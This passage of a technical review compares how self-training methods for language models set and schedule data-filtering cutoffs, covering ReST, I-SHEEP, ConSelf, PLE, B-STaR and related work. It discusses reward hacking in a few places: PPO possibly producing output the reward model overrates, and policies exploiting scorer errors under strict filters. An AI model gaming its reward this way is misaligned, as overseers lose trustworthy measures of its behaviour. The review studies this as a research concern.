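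The cutoff thus rises over one fixed dataset, so each training set is a subset of the one before. Every translation that scores above 0.9, for example, was already in the set above 0.8. The method runs several Improve steps per Grow step because generating the samples takes a lot of compute. On IWSLT 2014, a German-to-English benchmark, a Grow step produced 100 translations of each sentence, or 16 million in all. On a larger Chinese-to-English benchmark, it produced 890 million.

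The first cutoff has to be above the dataset's average score, so that a policy that reproduces the kept translations will score higher than the dataset did. Gulcehre and colleagues took their cutoffs from the sequence 0.0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.0 means training on everything. Runs with fewer steps skipped the lowest values. They used five Improve steps on IWSLT 2014, four on the Chinese-to-English benchmark and two on an internal collection of web text, and they say the number should be tuned for each dataset.

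Each increase in the cutoff leaves a smaller training set, and language models overfit small sets quickly. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore start every Improve step from the previous step's policy and lower the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model. The early steps train the policy on a broad set of decent translations, and the later ones use smaller updates to move it towards the best. The early steps give the policy a better starting point for training on scarce data, though in the ideal case they would have no effect on the final policy.

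After each Grow step, ReST picks new cutoffs, starting just above the new average. Over a long run the cutoff would climb, drop back and climb again. ReST is the usual precedent for rising thresholds, but its cutoff rises within a round, and it did not test one that keeps rising from round to round.

### What the rewards show

Gulcehre and colleagues report these average rewards for IWSLT 2014, on a scale from 0 to 100:

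| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Human translations only (supervised baseline) | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| Online reinforcement learning | 71.6 |

Adding 16 million unfiltered translations raised the score by one point, and filtering them raised it by almost six more. This agrees with the earlier finding that self-training needs selection.

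The size of the gain also shows how far real training is from the ideal case. The last Improve step trained only on translations that scored above 0.99, yet the resulting policy averaged about 0.78 on new sentences. This is probably because the translation model was too small to copy its best outputs exactly, and because a single cutoff for all sentences draws most of its training data from easy ones, while the test includes hard ones. The policy still produced many middling translations, so a second Grow step had plenty to filter, and it added 5.3 points. That step also doubled the samples from 16 million to 32 million, so the gain does not come from repetition alone. On the internal web text, the second Grow step added only 0.8 points.

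Rewards rose with every Improve step on all three datasets, but each step both raised the cutoff and gave the policy up to 500,000 more training updates. Gulcehre and colleagues do not report a run that held the cutoff at one high value for the same total number of updates, so the gains could come from the gradual rise in the cutoff, its final value or the longer training.

Their appendix does compare three ways of setting the cutoff on IWSLT 2014. The main experiments use one value of τ for every sentence, which can leave hard sentences with no training data. A second version keeps a top percentile of each sentence's own translations. A third sets each sentence's cutoff between its average and its best score:

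τ = γ × best + (1 − γ) × average,

with γ rising at each Improve step. With γ at 0.5, a sentence whose translations average 0.6 and peak at 0.9 has a cutoff of 0.75, and a harder one that averages 0.3 and peaks at 0.5 has a cutoff of 0.4. All three versions gave similar results. For percentiles, the reward rose with strictness but levelled off beyond the 90th. So for this task, losing the hard sentences seems to have cost little, at least as the reward model measures it. The choice of schedule mattered more. Gulcehre and colleagues found that the starting value of γ and the number of Improve steps had a large effect on the final reward.

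ReST did much better than PPO, an online reinforcement learning method that samples and updates continuously. PPO had access to a similar amount of data and scored 71.6. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human reference translations, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's stayed the same. Gulcehre and colleagues take the fall as a possible sign of reward hacking by PPO. ReST's steady BLEU score is some evidence that its policy had not learned to produce nonsense that the reward model scored highly.

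After ReST training, the policy's translations still varied enough for further selection to help. The best of fewer than 10 translations from the best ReST policy, as picked by the reward model, scored as well as the best of 200 from the supervised baseline. The best of 200 translations from a policy trained with three Improve steps reached the maximum score of 1, above the human references. Both results use scores from the same reward model that filtered the training data, so they show that the translations vary in reward score but not that people would prefer the highest-scoring ones.

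### What human raters preferred

Gulcehre and colleagues then showed human raters a source sentence with two translations, one from the supervised baseline and one from a ReST policy. The raters scored each from 0 to 6. Every version of ReST beat the baseline, but the raters ranked the versions differently from the reward model. Rewards kept rising with more Grow steps, whereas the human scores were highest after one.

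The researchers' explanation is that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's translations move away from those the reward model was trained on. Most of its training examples were good translations, and its scores varied widely on translations that people rated 3 or below. It sometimes gave a translation a higher score when the researchers repeated the sentence. A high cutoff therefore admits some good translations and some that the reward model overrates, and a new Grow step lets the policy produce more of both. One version of ReST, which used a training objective that penalised distance from the original policy, did well with the human raters even though plain supervised fine-tuning received higher rewards.

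Keeping human translations in the dataset was meant to limit this drift, but they had little influence because they made up about 1% of the IWSLT data, with 100 generated translations for each human one, and had to pass the same rising cutoff. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest, but did not try, collecting new human ratings of the latest policy's outputs between Grow steps and updating the reward model with them.

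This is the paper's most useful result for alignment. The schedule raised the score on new sentences at every step, as designed, so a developer who watched only that score would have chosen the second Grow step, which the raters liked less.

### Pass/fail scores leave nothing to schedule

Four months later, *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) adapted ReST to mathematics and programming as ReST-EM. The name comes from expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating which samples are good and fitting a model to them. The verifier gives only a pass or a fail, so raising the cutoff does not change which answers the filter keeps. A second Improve step at a higher cutoff would train on the same data, so ReST-EM runs one Improve step per batch of answers. A rising schedule would need a graded score, such as the share of unit tests a program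 passes.

Other settings, such as a cap on the number of solutions per problem, can determine the training set in place of the cutoff. Singh and colleagues drew 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem, and kept at most 10 correct ones per problem. Without this cap, easy problems would have dominated the training set. Even with it, roughly a third of the 7,500 mathematics training problems contributed nothing, because only about 5,000 had at least one correct solution.

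Singh and colleagues trained several sizes of PaLM 2, a Google language model, and found that the value of extra rounds depended on the dataset. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the largest model solved 41% of test problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three, a total gain of about 6 points over the original model. On the programming benchmark APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and performance fell in the second. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising on both datasets. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS had only 2,342 training problems, less than a third as many as MATH. The decline occurred even though the verifier was accurate and stayed the same in every round.

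They also tested whether repeated rounds add anything beyond more data. One round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3% on MATH, slightly below the 41% from two ordinary rounds. This is only weak evidence for drawing fresh samples from an improved policy, because the difference is small and the variation between runs was not measured. In another of their experiments, training on 4,000 questions gave a slightly worse model than training on 2,000. They attributed this to variation between runs, but could not afford to repeat the runs to measure it.

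After Singh and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, its pass@k was higher than the original model's for every k they tested, and the gap was usually largest at k = 1. This suggests that filtering made correct answers more likely without removing less common ways of reaching them, at least over these few rounds. Restarting from the original model each round worked about as well on APPS as continuing from the previous round's model, but much better on a programming test the model had not trained for. All of these results concern problem solving, and none measures how a model treats its users.

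### Sweeps of a fixed cutoff

A more direct way to study strictness is to fix the cutoff for a whole run and compare runs with different values. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for instruction following with a method called I-SHEEP. The model writes instructions, starting from a small set of examples, and then answers them. It rates each instruction-answer pair from 1 to 10 for the answer's quality and for how well the answer follows the instruction. The researchers discard pairs that score below the cutoff and train the original model on the rest. Because this removes whole pairs, a stricter cutoff changes which instructions the model is trained on, as well as which answers.

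Liang and colleagues compared runs without self-rating to runs with cutoffs of up to 9. After three rounds, performance tended to rise with the cutoff. They chose 8, but wrote that 6, 7 and 9 were also workable. The exact value may have mattered so little because the model generated 10,000 pairs per round, while the published training settings cap the training set at 3,000. As long as more than 3,000 pairs pass, a stricter cutoff raises the average rating without shrinking the training set.

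The filter's benefit appeared only in later rounds. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model scored 35.7% after one round both with and without self-rating. After three rounds, it scored 41.2% with self-rating and 37.5% without. One possible explanation is that, without the filter, each round's bad examples teach the model to write worse examples for the next, so errors accumulate. The self-ratings may also have become more accurate as the model improved.

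With the cutoff fixed at 8, IFEval accuracy rose and then fell for every model size. The table gives the percentage of prompts whose answer met all the instructions, for four of the six sizes.

| Model size (parameters) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 15.5 | 16.3 | 13.7 | | | |
| 7 billion | 28.5 | 30.1 | 29.2 | | | |
| 32 billion | 33.5 | 36.0 | 36.4 | 33.8 | | |
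| 72 billion | 35.7 | 37.3 | 41.2 | 42.1 | 44.6 | 42.3 |

Larger models kept improving for longer. The experiment cannot show whether a changing cutoff would have delayed the decline, because all of these runs used the same cutoff.

IFEval scores also did not reveal a serious loss in second-turn performance. On MT-Bench, a two-turn conversation test judged by a GPT model, the 72-billion-parameter model's average second-turn score fell from 7.6 out of 10 after round 3 to 3.5 after round 4. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to the training data, which contained only single-turn exchanges. The self-ratings could not reveal this problem because each pair could be excellent even though the dataset lacked the multi-turn conversations the model needed to practise.

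The choice of score mattered more than the position of the cutoff. Liang and colleagues also tried filtering by perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, and discarded everything above 50. IFEval accuracy fell from 36.6% to 33.3% over three rounds. Low perplexity does not guarantee quality, and selecting for it pushes the model towards what it already does.

### Filtering problems instead of answers

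Zhang, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus*, report a clearer optimum. Their method, ConSelf, trains a model to program without reference solutions or known correct outputs. It has one round and applies its cutoff to problems rather than individual answers.

For each problem the model writes 15 programs. The researchers run them on the same test inputs and group the programs that produce identical outputs. They then compute the entropy of the groups,

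H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of working programs in group i. If 12 programs agree and the other 3 agree on something else, H is 0.50. If the programs form five groups of three, H is 1.61, and if all 15 differ it is 2.71. After rescaling these values to run from 0 to 1, ConSelf keeps problems with an entropy above 0 and below a cutoff. On that scale, with 2.71 as the maximum, the first problem scores 0.18 and the second 0.59, so a cutoff of 0.3 keeps only the first.

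ConSelf drops problems with high entropy, which suggests that the model is guessing, and problems with zero entropy, where all the programs behave alike and can't be ranked. For each remaining problem, it treats the program that agrees most with the others as better and pairs it with up to three that agree less. It trains on these pairs with a version of DPO that gives more weight to pairs whose preferred program has wide agreement.

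Zhang and colleagues lowered the cutoff from 1.0, which admits almost everything, to 0.1 on the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder. Performance rose as they tightened the filter, peaked at 0.3 and then declined. To find out why, they checked the pairs against the known correct outputs, which they had not used in training. The share of pairs in which the preferred program was right and the other wrong rose from about 15% with the loosest filter to over 60% with the strictest, but the number of such pairs fell as the filter tightened.

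At the chosen cutoff, ConSelf trained on 6,372 pairs, while ordinary DPO without the filter trained on 46,734. Average accuracy on four programming benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 63.3% with ConSelf and fell to 60.1% with unfiltered DPO. Part of that difference comes from ConSelf's weighting by agreement. But the filter accounts for most of it, because weighting without the filter gave 61.0%, which is below the model's accuracy before this training.

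The best cutoff also depended on the model. Using a separate validation set, Zhang and colleagues chose an entropy cutoff of 0.3 for DeepSeek-Coder and the weaker CodeLlama, but 0.55 for the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder. This is plausibly because a stronger model's most common answer is more often right even when its programs produce different outputs. If so, a model that improves over several rounds might benefit from a looser cutoff in later rounds, but ConSelf can't test this because it uses only one round.

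### Purity against quantity

The rise and fall in ConSelf's results reflect a trade-off that any imperfect filter faces. Suppose a policy generates 10,000 answers, of which 2,500 are good, and the scorer only roughly separates good from bad. The figures below are invented to show the pattern.

| Cutoff | Good answers kept | Bad answers kept | Share of kept answers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
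| Loose | 2,000 | 3,000 | 40% |
| Medium | 1,250 | 750 | 63% |
| Strict | 250 | 75 | 77% |

Moving from the loose cutoff to the medium one removes 2,250 bad answers and 750 good ones. The strict cutoff removes another 1,000 good answers but only 675 more bad ones. The strict set has the highest proportion of good answers, but it contains only a tenth of all the good ones, probably the most familiar kind. The best choice depends on how much damage a bad example does and how many good ones the model needs. If the developers draw ten times as many answers, the strict cutoff yields 2,500 good ones and becomes much more attractive.

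This calculation helps reconcile the experiments. High cutoffs did well in I-SHEEP, where the cap on the training set may have hidden the harm from strict filtering. In ConSelf, nothing made up for the lost data, and an intermediate cutoff did best. ReST started with millions of translations and used its loose cutoffs first, so the policy had already learned from the larger sets by the time data became scarce. The calculation also shows that the best cutoff found in a sweep, such as 0.3 or 8, applies only to the scorer, model and number of samples used, so developers who change any of these need to search again.

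The table is based on the assumption that stricter filtering always yields a purer set. This is wrong if the highest-scoring answers exploit the scorer, as with ReST's repeated sentences. Beyond some point, a higher cutoff would then reduce both the size and the quality of the set.

Developers can also apply a cutoff when they train the scorer. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) used self-training to build a reward model that explains its judgements before giving them. They first trained it on a million labelled comparisons between answers. In each of three further rounds, the model judged a new batch of 500,000 unlabelled comparisons, each several times. The researchers kept the majority verdict unless the model's confidence fell below a set value. A second model wrote the explanations, and the researchers removed any that were malformed or too long. They added the remaining examples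 to the existing training data.

Here the filter selects verdicts about answers, and the judge is the model trained on them. The finished 8-billion-parameter reward model picked the better answer 85.7% of the time on the RM-Bench test, against 79.2% for a similar model trained only on the same labelled comparisons. This gain combines the effects of extra data, written explanations and a final stage of training on human-written feedback, so it does not measure the confidence cutoff's contribution. When Wang and colleagues varied the amount of training data up to 2.5 million examples, accuracy generally rose with more data, but most of the improvement came in the first 1.5 million. Majority voting and a confidence cutoff remove verdicts on which the model is inconsistent or uncertain, but they do not remove a bias that it applies consistently and confidently. Such a bias would carry over to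 any policy trained with that reward model.

### Stopping when too few answers pass

A filter can also help decide when to stop training. Guo, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Instruction-Free LLM Self-Alignment with Limited Samples*, start with 64 examples of good answers in an area such as hate speech or discrimination. In each round, the model imitates these and earlier examples to write 512 new question-answer pairs. A filter removes questions that repeat or closely resemble existing ones, answers that merely restate the question, and anything shorter than five words. Training ends when fewer than 30% of the new pairs survive. The safety experiments also limit training to four rounds.

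The method uses no reward model, so the acceptance rate mainly measures whether the model can still produce something new. The stopping rule keeps the model from training on ever smaller variations of its own examples, but it acts late. The published algorithm checks the acceptance rate after each round's training, when the model has already learned from the small batch that triggers the stop. An earlier warning would require checking the rate before training.

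For their main results, which concern alignment, they used a separate classifier to judge whether answers to 250 prompts in each of three areas were harmful. For LLaMA-7B, the harmful share was 14.9% after one round and 5.6% after two. A single round with 1,024 new pairs, as many as in two ordinary rounds, left it at 12.8%. For OPT-6.7B, a model of similar size, the share was 12% after the single large round and 9.2% after two ordinary ones. These results support fresh samples more strongly than the small difference that Singh and colleagues found in mathematics, though they come from small models and an automatic judge. Stopping after one round could also have misled the researchers, because the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, went from 29.5% harmful answers to 34.9% after one round and then to 22.1% after two.

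The 30% rule does not apply directly to filters that score quality. Under an absolute cutoff, an improving policy has more of its answers accepted, so a low acceptance rate usually means the cutoff was too high for the policy from the start. Under a rising threshold, the rate can fall because the threshold has risen faster than the policy has improved, and it may make sense to lower the cutoff and continue. Best-of-n always accepts the same share of answers, so the rule would never stop a best-of-n run.

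Gulcehre and colleagues instead ended each Improve step when the reward on held-out sentences stopped rising. This protects against overfitting the training sentences, but not against a flawed reward model. Human raters judged the second Grow step worse than the first, even though the reward on held-out sentences was still rising.

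## Experiments with cutoffs that loosen or adapt

The case for loosening a cutoff over time comes from work on self-training classifiers. A new classifier makes many mistakes, but fewer among the labels it is most confident in. Training on those labels improves the classifier, so its less confident labels become more reliable and developers can start to accept them too. The widening percentiles that Amini and colleagues describe follow this reasoning.

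Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Progressive Purification for Instance-Dependent Partial Label Learning*, apply it to data in which each example has several candidate labels and only one is right. For instance, an annotator might have tagged a blurred photograph as both "wolf" and "husky". In every pass over the data, their method updates the classifier and then removes some of the wrong candidates. They prove that the region where the classifier is reliable keeps growing, and that under mild assumptions the classifier eventually comes close to the best possible one.

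The argument does not transfer fully to language models. Training a classifier does not change the photographs in its dataset, so a photograph that misses the first cutoff is still there when the cutoff drops. A language model writes its own training data, and in the ideal case training stops it from writing the answers that a looser cutoff would later admit. Lowering the cutoff can help only if the model still writes some of those answers after real training, or if the cutoff does something other than discard answers.

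One part of the argument does transfer, which is that middling answers become worth keeping as the policy makes fewer mistakes, even if the scorer is no better. Suppose 10% of a policy's correct answers and 5% of its wrong ones get middling scores. When the policy is right 20% of the time, 1,000 answers include 20 correct and 40 wrong ones with middling scores, so two thirds of these are wrong. When it is right 60% of the time, they include 60 correct and 20 wrong ones. This fits the higher cutoff that suited the stronger model in ConSelf. The example assumes that the scorer's error rates stay the same, which is not true if the policy is learning to exploit the scorer's errors.

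### PLE: a falling threshold on margins

Liu, Xu and Geng (2024), in *Progressively Label Enhancement for Large Language Model Alignment*, brought the decaying threshold into alignment training with their method, PLE. They trained Llama-3-8B on a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each prompt, the policy writes one answer from the prompt alone and another from the prompt plus three short principles, which are to be ethical, informative and helpful. The guided answer may refuse a request for help with embezzlement that the plain answer grants, but the two will be much alike if the prompt is about what to wear to a job interview.

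A reward model scores both answers. Let m be the margin, the guided answer's score minus the plain one's. If m is above the threshold τ, a ranking loss raises the probability of the guided answer and lowers that of the plain one. Both changes apply to the prompt without the principles, so the policy learns to behave as if it had read them. If m is at or below τ, PLE treats the answers as similar in quality and fine-tunes on both, giving each the weight

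w = 2eˢ / (eˢ + eˢ′) − 1,

where s is the answer's own score and s′ is the other's.

The guided answer's weight is tanh(m/2), where m is the margin, and the plain answer's weight is its negative. Training therefore still pushes the policy towards the higher-scoring answer and away from the other, only more gently. Liu, Xu and Geng nevertheless present this weighting as a way to use both answers. A pair with a margin of 0.1 has a weight of 0.05. If the threshold is 0.2, a pair just below it has a weight of 0.10, and a pair just above it counts in full. Crossing the threshold thus raises a pair's influence about tenfold, but PLE still trains on the pairs below it, so the ideal-case result about cutoffs does not apply.

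Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.18 lets pairs with margins between those values count in full. By the usual formula for reward models, a margin of 0.19 means that a person would prefer the guided answer about 55% of the time, which is barely better than chance. During training, the average scores of both kinds of answer rose and the gap between them narrowed, because the policy relied less on the principles. The threshold is lowered because fewer and fewer pairs would count in full if it stayed fixed.

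The threshold starts at 0.2 and the decay factor is 0.9. In the 2024 text, both the formula and the algorithm set the threshold to its initial value times the factor, so it would drop to 0.18 after the first training step and stay there. If the factor compounded instead, the threshold would be 0.162 after two steps and below 0.01 after 29. The abstract of the version published at the ICML conference in 2025 describes the threshold only as "dynamic". Each step processes one small batch of prompts, so on either reading the threshold is nearly constant for most of a run of several hundred steps, at 0.18 or close to zero.

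The paper also proves that a policy trained with a steadily falling threshold ends up close to the ideal policy, defined as the one with the highest expected reward. The proof assumes that, above some margin, the starting policy already gives every guided answer a higher probability than the plain one, and that margins are spread fairly evenly, without gaps. Its most demanding assumption is that if the policy correctly ranks all pairs with larger margins than the current prompt's, its answer probabilities on that prompt are already near the ideal policy's. The threshold can then fall a little at a time, because correct rankings above it guarantee correct rankings just below it.

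That assumption is doubtful for alignment, because a policy could refuse every blatantly harmful request and still misjudge borderline ones. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because it measures closeness by the difference in the probability of a given answer. Almost any long answer has a probability near zero under almost any policy, so two policies that behave very differently could count as close. The theorem also offers no protection against reward hacking, because it defines the ideal by the reward model's scores.

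On held-out prompts, the average reward and the perplexity (lower is better) were as follows.

| Training | Average reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | −1.80 | 14.36 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.34 | 8.42 |
| DPO | −0.96 | 15.59 |
| PPO | −0.87 | 16.35 |
| RAFT | −0.82 | 8.52 |
| PLE | −0.75 | 8.45 |

PLE leads RAFT by 0.07, which by the same formula corresponds to winning about 52% of comparisons. Judgements by a Claude model and by five human annotators also favoured PLE, though on only 50 prompts. These results concern alignment behaviour, but they don't isolate the effect of the threshold, because RAFT trained only on the best of four answers per prompt, while PLE also used written principles and learned from the worse answers. The 2024 text reports no run with a fixed threshold, so it gives no evidence that decaying the threshold helped.

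### B-STaR: settings chosen again each round

Zeng and colleagues let measurements set the cutoff instead of a schedule. Their method, B-STaR, trains on mathematics problems with known answers. Each solution's score is

r = 1(final answer is correct) + step score,

where the first term is 1 or 0. The step score comes from a *process reward model*, which rates every step of a solution. They take the lowest rating in the solution and rescale it to run from −1 to 1.

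To compare settings they define a *balance score* for each problem:

min(n′/n\*, 1) × n′/n.

Here n is the number of solutions that pass the cutoff, n′ is the number of different correct solutions among them, and n\* is the number of correct solutions wanted per problem. The first factor measures quantity, and its cap at 1 stops easy problems with dozens of correct solutions from dominating the average. The second factor measures purity. In the mathematics runs, each round needed 67,500 training examples from 11,500 problems, so n\* is 6 after rounding up.

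Suppose the policy writes 64 solutions to a problem and 16 are correct, all of them different. With no filter, the balance score is 1 × 16/64, or 0.25. A strict cutoff that keeps two solutions, both correct, scores 2/6 × 1, or 0.33. A medium cutoff that keeps eight correct solutions and two wrong ones scores 1 × 8/10, or 0.80. If only three of the 64 were correct, no cutoff could score more than 0.5, but a different sampling temperature might produce more correct solutions. B-STaR therefore chooses the temperature and the cutoff together.

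At the start of each of nine rounds, the program tests eight temperatures, from 0.5 to 1.2, and 21 cutoffs, from −1 to 1, on 600 training problems. It picks the pair with the highest average balance score and uses it for the whole round. If the search draws 64 solutions per problem at every temperature, it needs about 307,000 solutions, compared with 736,000 for the round itself, though Zeng and colleagues call the extra computation negligible. Trying more cutoffs adds almost no computation, since the program can apply them all to the same solutions.

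The temperature started at 0.5, reached 1.1 by the fifth round and mostly stayed there. The cutoff dropped from 0 in the first round to −0.1 in the second and did not change again. In a search over finer steps, the cutoff fell slowly from −0.02 to −0.15 by the eighth round, then rose to −0.06 in the ninth. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a weak model needs stricter filtering than a strong one.

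The published formula makes this drift hard to explain. A correct solution scores at least 1 − 1 = 0, so a cutoff of 0 already passes practically all of them. Lowering it to −0.1 would add only wrong solutions, which would reduce the balance score. The scores in the runs were probably scaled differently from the description, so it is unclear what kind of solution the looser cutoff let in.

The runs started from Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The trained models solved these percentages of test problems from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MATH, which is harder.

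| Temperature and cutoff | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Both fixed at the defaults (1.0 and 0) | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| Only the cutoff adapts | 49.1 | 24.6 |
| Only the temperature adapts | 53.1 | 25.0 |
| Both adapt | 53.8 | 27.8 |
| Both fixed at their late values (1.1 and −0.1) | 40.4 | 18.2 |

On GSM8K, adapting the temperature alone accounted for 6.3 of the 7 points gained. On MATH, adapting both the temperature and the cutoff gained 4.6 points, more than the 3.2 expected from adding their separate gains. But the MATH test had only 500 problems, so the 1.4 points from adapting the cutoff amount to seven problems. The standard error of a single score near 25% is about 1.9 points. Zeng and colleagues do not report error bars or the number of random seeds, and they give B-STaR's GSM8K score as 53.8 in one place and 53.1 in another. This evidence makes a benefit from adapting the cutoff plausible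 but does not establish it.

Using the late values from the start lowered scores by 6.4 points on GSM8K and 5.0 on MATH compared with the defaults, although each setting differed by only 0.1. This suggests that settings suited to a trained policy can harm an early one, but the run changed both the temperature and the cutoff, so it is unclear which was responsible. Zeng and colleagues also tried a grid of 20 fixed combinations, and none matched B-STaR. They did not test a preset schedule that followed the same path as B-STaR, or a reversed one, so raising the temperature on a timetable might have worked as well as measuring every round.

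Their results on other tasks also suggest that temperature is the main cause. For programming problems and multiple-choice science questions, the verifier returned only pass or fail, so only the temperature could adapt. This still raised accuracy over the same training at fixed settings, from 17.3% to 19.6% on programming and from 71.2% to 73.0% on science. In mathematics, the advantage of adapting both settings shrank to between one and two points with the stronger Llama-3.1-8B.

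B-STaR also kept its solutions more varied. On MATH, its pass@32 was 67.2%, compared with 62.6% for the fixed defaults, and it found at least four different correct solutions to 42.2% of problems, compared with 39.2%. Higher temperatures in later rounds are a likely reason, since repeated training tends to make answers more alike and higher temperatures counteract this.

These experiments all concern problem solving, and the method would be hard to apply to alignment because computing the balance score requires knowing which answers are correct. For honesty or harmlessness, developers would have to replace n′ with a reward model's output, and the cutoff would then depend on the same model whose errors it is supposed to limit. They could instead use periodic samples of human judgements, because the search uses only a small subset of prompts.

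### Changing the order

Unlike PLE and B-STaR, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a schedule against its reverse, using a model that describes images. Such models often mention objects that are not in the picture. The paper's method, APASI, has the model describe an image, then replaces some sentences with invented ones to make a worse version. The model writes the invented sentences without seeing the image, starting from an object that often appears alongside the real ones, such as a chair near a sofa. DPO then trains the model to favour the original description.

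APASI has no filter because it constructs the worse answer itself, by replacing some of a description's sentences with false ones. The schedule controls the share of sentences replaced, which determines how easily the model can tell the two descriptions apart. Over three rounds, the share falls from 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.2, or from about three false sentences to one in a typical description of 5.5 sentences. Like a decaying margin threshold, this schedule presents clear differences first and subtle ones later.

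Lu and colleagues compared this with a share that rose from 0.2 to 0.6 and with shares fixed at 0.2 and 0.6. The falling schedule improved steadily and had the highest score after three rounds, 3.6% above its first-round score. The other three fluctuated. The run fixed at 0.2 is the most informative control. A low share works better than a high one when there is only one round, so the falling schedule ends on a better setting than the rising one. The run fixed at 0.2 used the low share throughout and still scored lower than the falling schedule, which suggests that the earlier, easier pairs helped as well.

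This is direct evidence about order, but it covers only one model and one benchmark, MMVet, which measures general ability with images rather than the hallucinations that APASI is meant to reduce. On a hallucination test, the untrained model invented an object in 51.0% of its descriptions. One round at 0.2 lowered this to 38.1%, and the three-round falling schedule lowered it to 31.7%. A single round with over five times as many images lowered it to 23.2%, so more data reduced hallucinations more than the schedule did.

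In the single-round tests, pairs could also be too subtle. Lowering the share of replaced sentences from 0.6 to 0.2 cut the rate of invented objects from 46.4% to 38.1%, but at 0.1 the rate rose to 49.2%. At that share, the number of replaced sentences rounds down to zero in about half the descriptions, which leaves the model nothing to learn from in those pairs.

Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *An Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Self-Alignment Framework for Large Language Models*, tested the number of stages instead of their order. Their method, UDASA, generates five answers to each prompt and scores each one's uncertainty. The score combines how much the five answers disagree, how weakly the prompt supports the answer according to a language-inference model, and how likely the answer is to be unsafe according to a safety classifier. UDASA pairs the least uncertain answer with a random other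 one. It then runs DPO on the pairs with large gaps in uncertainty, then medium gaps, then small ones.

The researchers built all the pairs before training, so their comparison of one to four stages measures the effect of dividing a fixed dataset, without any change in the answers the policy writes. They averaged scores from GPT-4 and human raters.

| Stages | Harmlessness (1–10) | Helpfulness (1–10) | Truthful and informative answers (%) | Positive reviews when asked for them (%) |
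|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5.9 | 6.1 | 64.3 | 71.8 |
| Two | 6.4 | 6.5 | 69.4 | 74.3 |
| Three | 7.0 | 7.2 | 74.2 | 82.6 |
| Four | 6.8 | 6.9 | 72.1 | 79.4 |

Three stages scored best on all of these alignment measures. But Sun and colleagues did not test the stages in reverse order or with randomly chosen pairs. Each stage has its own limit on training steps and its own 500-step warm-up, in which the learning rate climbs from a low value. A run with more stages may therefore train for longer or more gently, regardless of which pairs it uses.

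The thresholds between stages also seem to matter a lot. The stage comparison used thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6, while the main results used 0.4 and 0.7, chosen after a separate search. Harmlessness for the same 7-billion-parameter model was 7.0 in the stage comparison and 7.9 in the main results, a larger difference than the one between two stages and three. Either small changes to the thresholds have a large effect or the measurements are noisy. In both cases, the advantage of three stages over four is too small to rely on.

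### Large margins or small ones

PLE, APASI and UDASA all move from clear differences to subtle ones. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, use a similar order to train a reward model on its own judgements. They start with human labels for 15% of a dataset of paired answers. The reward model estimates the probability that each answer in the unlabelled pairs is good. At first they keep only pairs in which one answer is above 0.55 and the other below 0.45, and retrain the reward model on these along with the data from previous rounds. When too few pairs qualify, they switch to pairs whose probabilities differ by a set amount, and they stop when those run out.

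They describe the later pairs as harder, but the later rule is stricter for some pairs and looser for others. A pair rated 0.56 and 0.44 passes the early rule but would fail the later check, which looks for a difference of at least 0.3. A pair rated 0.90 and 0.55 fails the early rule and passes the later one. The switch changes the criterion from having one good answer and one bad to having one answer clearly better than the other.

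The first round raised the reward model's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points on average. The second round, which used more pairs of the same kind, helped least, and in one case accuracy fell. Accuracy rose again in the third round, after the switch. On helpfulness and harmlessness data, the reward model built on Llama-3-8B went from 56.9% accuracy to 68.6%, close to the 70.5% it reached with human labels for the whole dataset. This pattern is consistent with clear pairs no longer adding much useful information. But these were successive rounds of the same runs, so the third-round gain could come from another round with more data rather than from the new rule. The result is also only indirect evidence about training policies, although language models trained with these reward models did beat versions that had only supervised fine-tuning.

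Whether large or small margins are more useful also depends on whose margin it is. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, distinguish the *explicit* margin, which comes from a reward model, from the *implicit* margin, which comes from the policy. In DPO, the implicit margin between a better answer a and a worse answer b is

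β [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))],

where π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model and β is a constant. It measures how far training has already moved the policy towards a and away from b. The two margins often give contradictory ratings of the same pair, so the researchers combine them into one measure of how far the policy still has to go.

Suppose a reward model gives pair A a margin of 2.0 and pair B a margin of 1.0. A filter on these explicit margins would choose A over B. But if the policy's implicit margin is 1.9 for A and −0.5 for B, the policy has almost finished learning A and ranks B the wrong way round. The remaining gap is 0.1 for A and 1.5 for B, so the policy has more to learn from B. In experiments with several base models and training objectives, Huang, Wu and colleagues found that selecting pairs by their combined measure consistently worked better than selecting by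 existing measures. Their measure also worked on answers the models wrote themselves, and results kept improving with more rounds and larger datasets.

The combined measure is an alternative to setting a schedule in advance. With a fixed reward model, a pair's explicit margin never changes, so a filter that uses it will keep selecting pairs the policy has already learned. The combined measure drops those pairs as the policy improves. But its target still comes from the reward model, so a pair that the reward model ranks wrongly by a wide margin scores highly until the policy has learned the mistake.

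### Why rising and falling thresholds need not conflict

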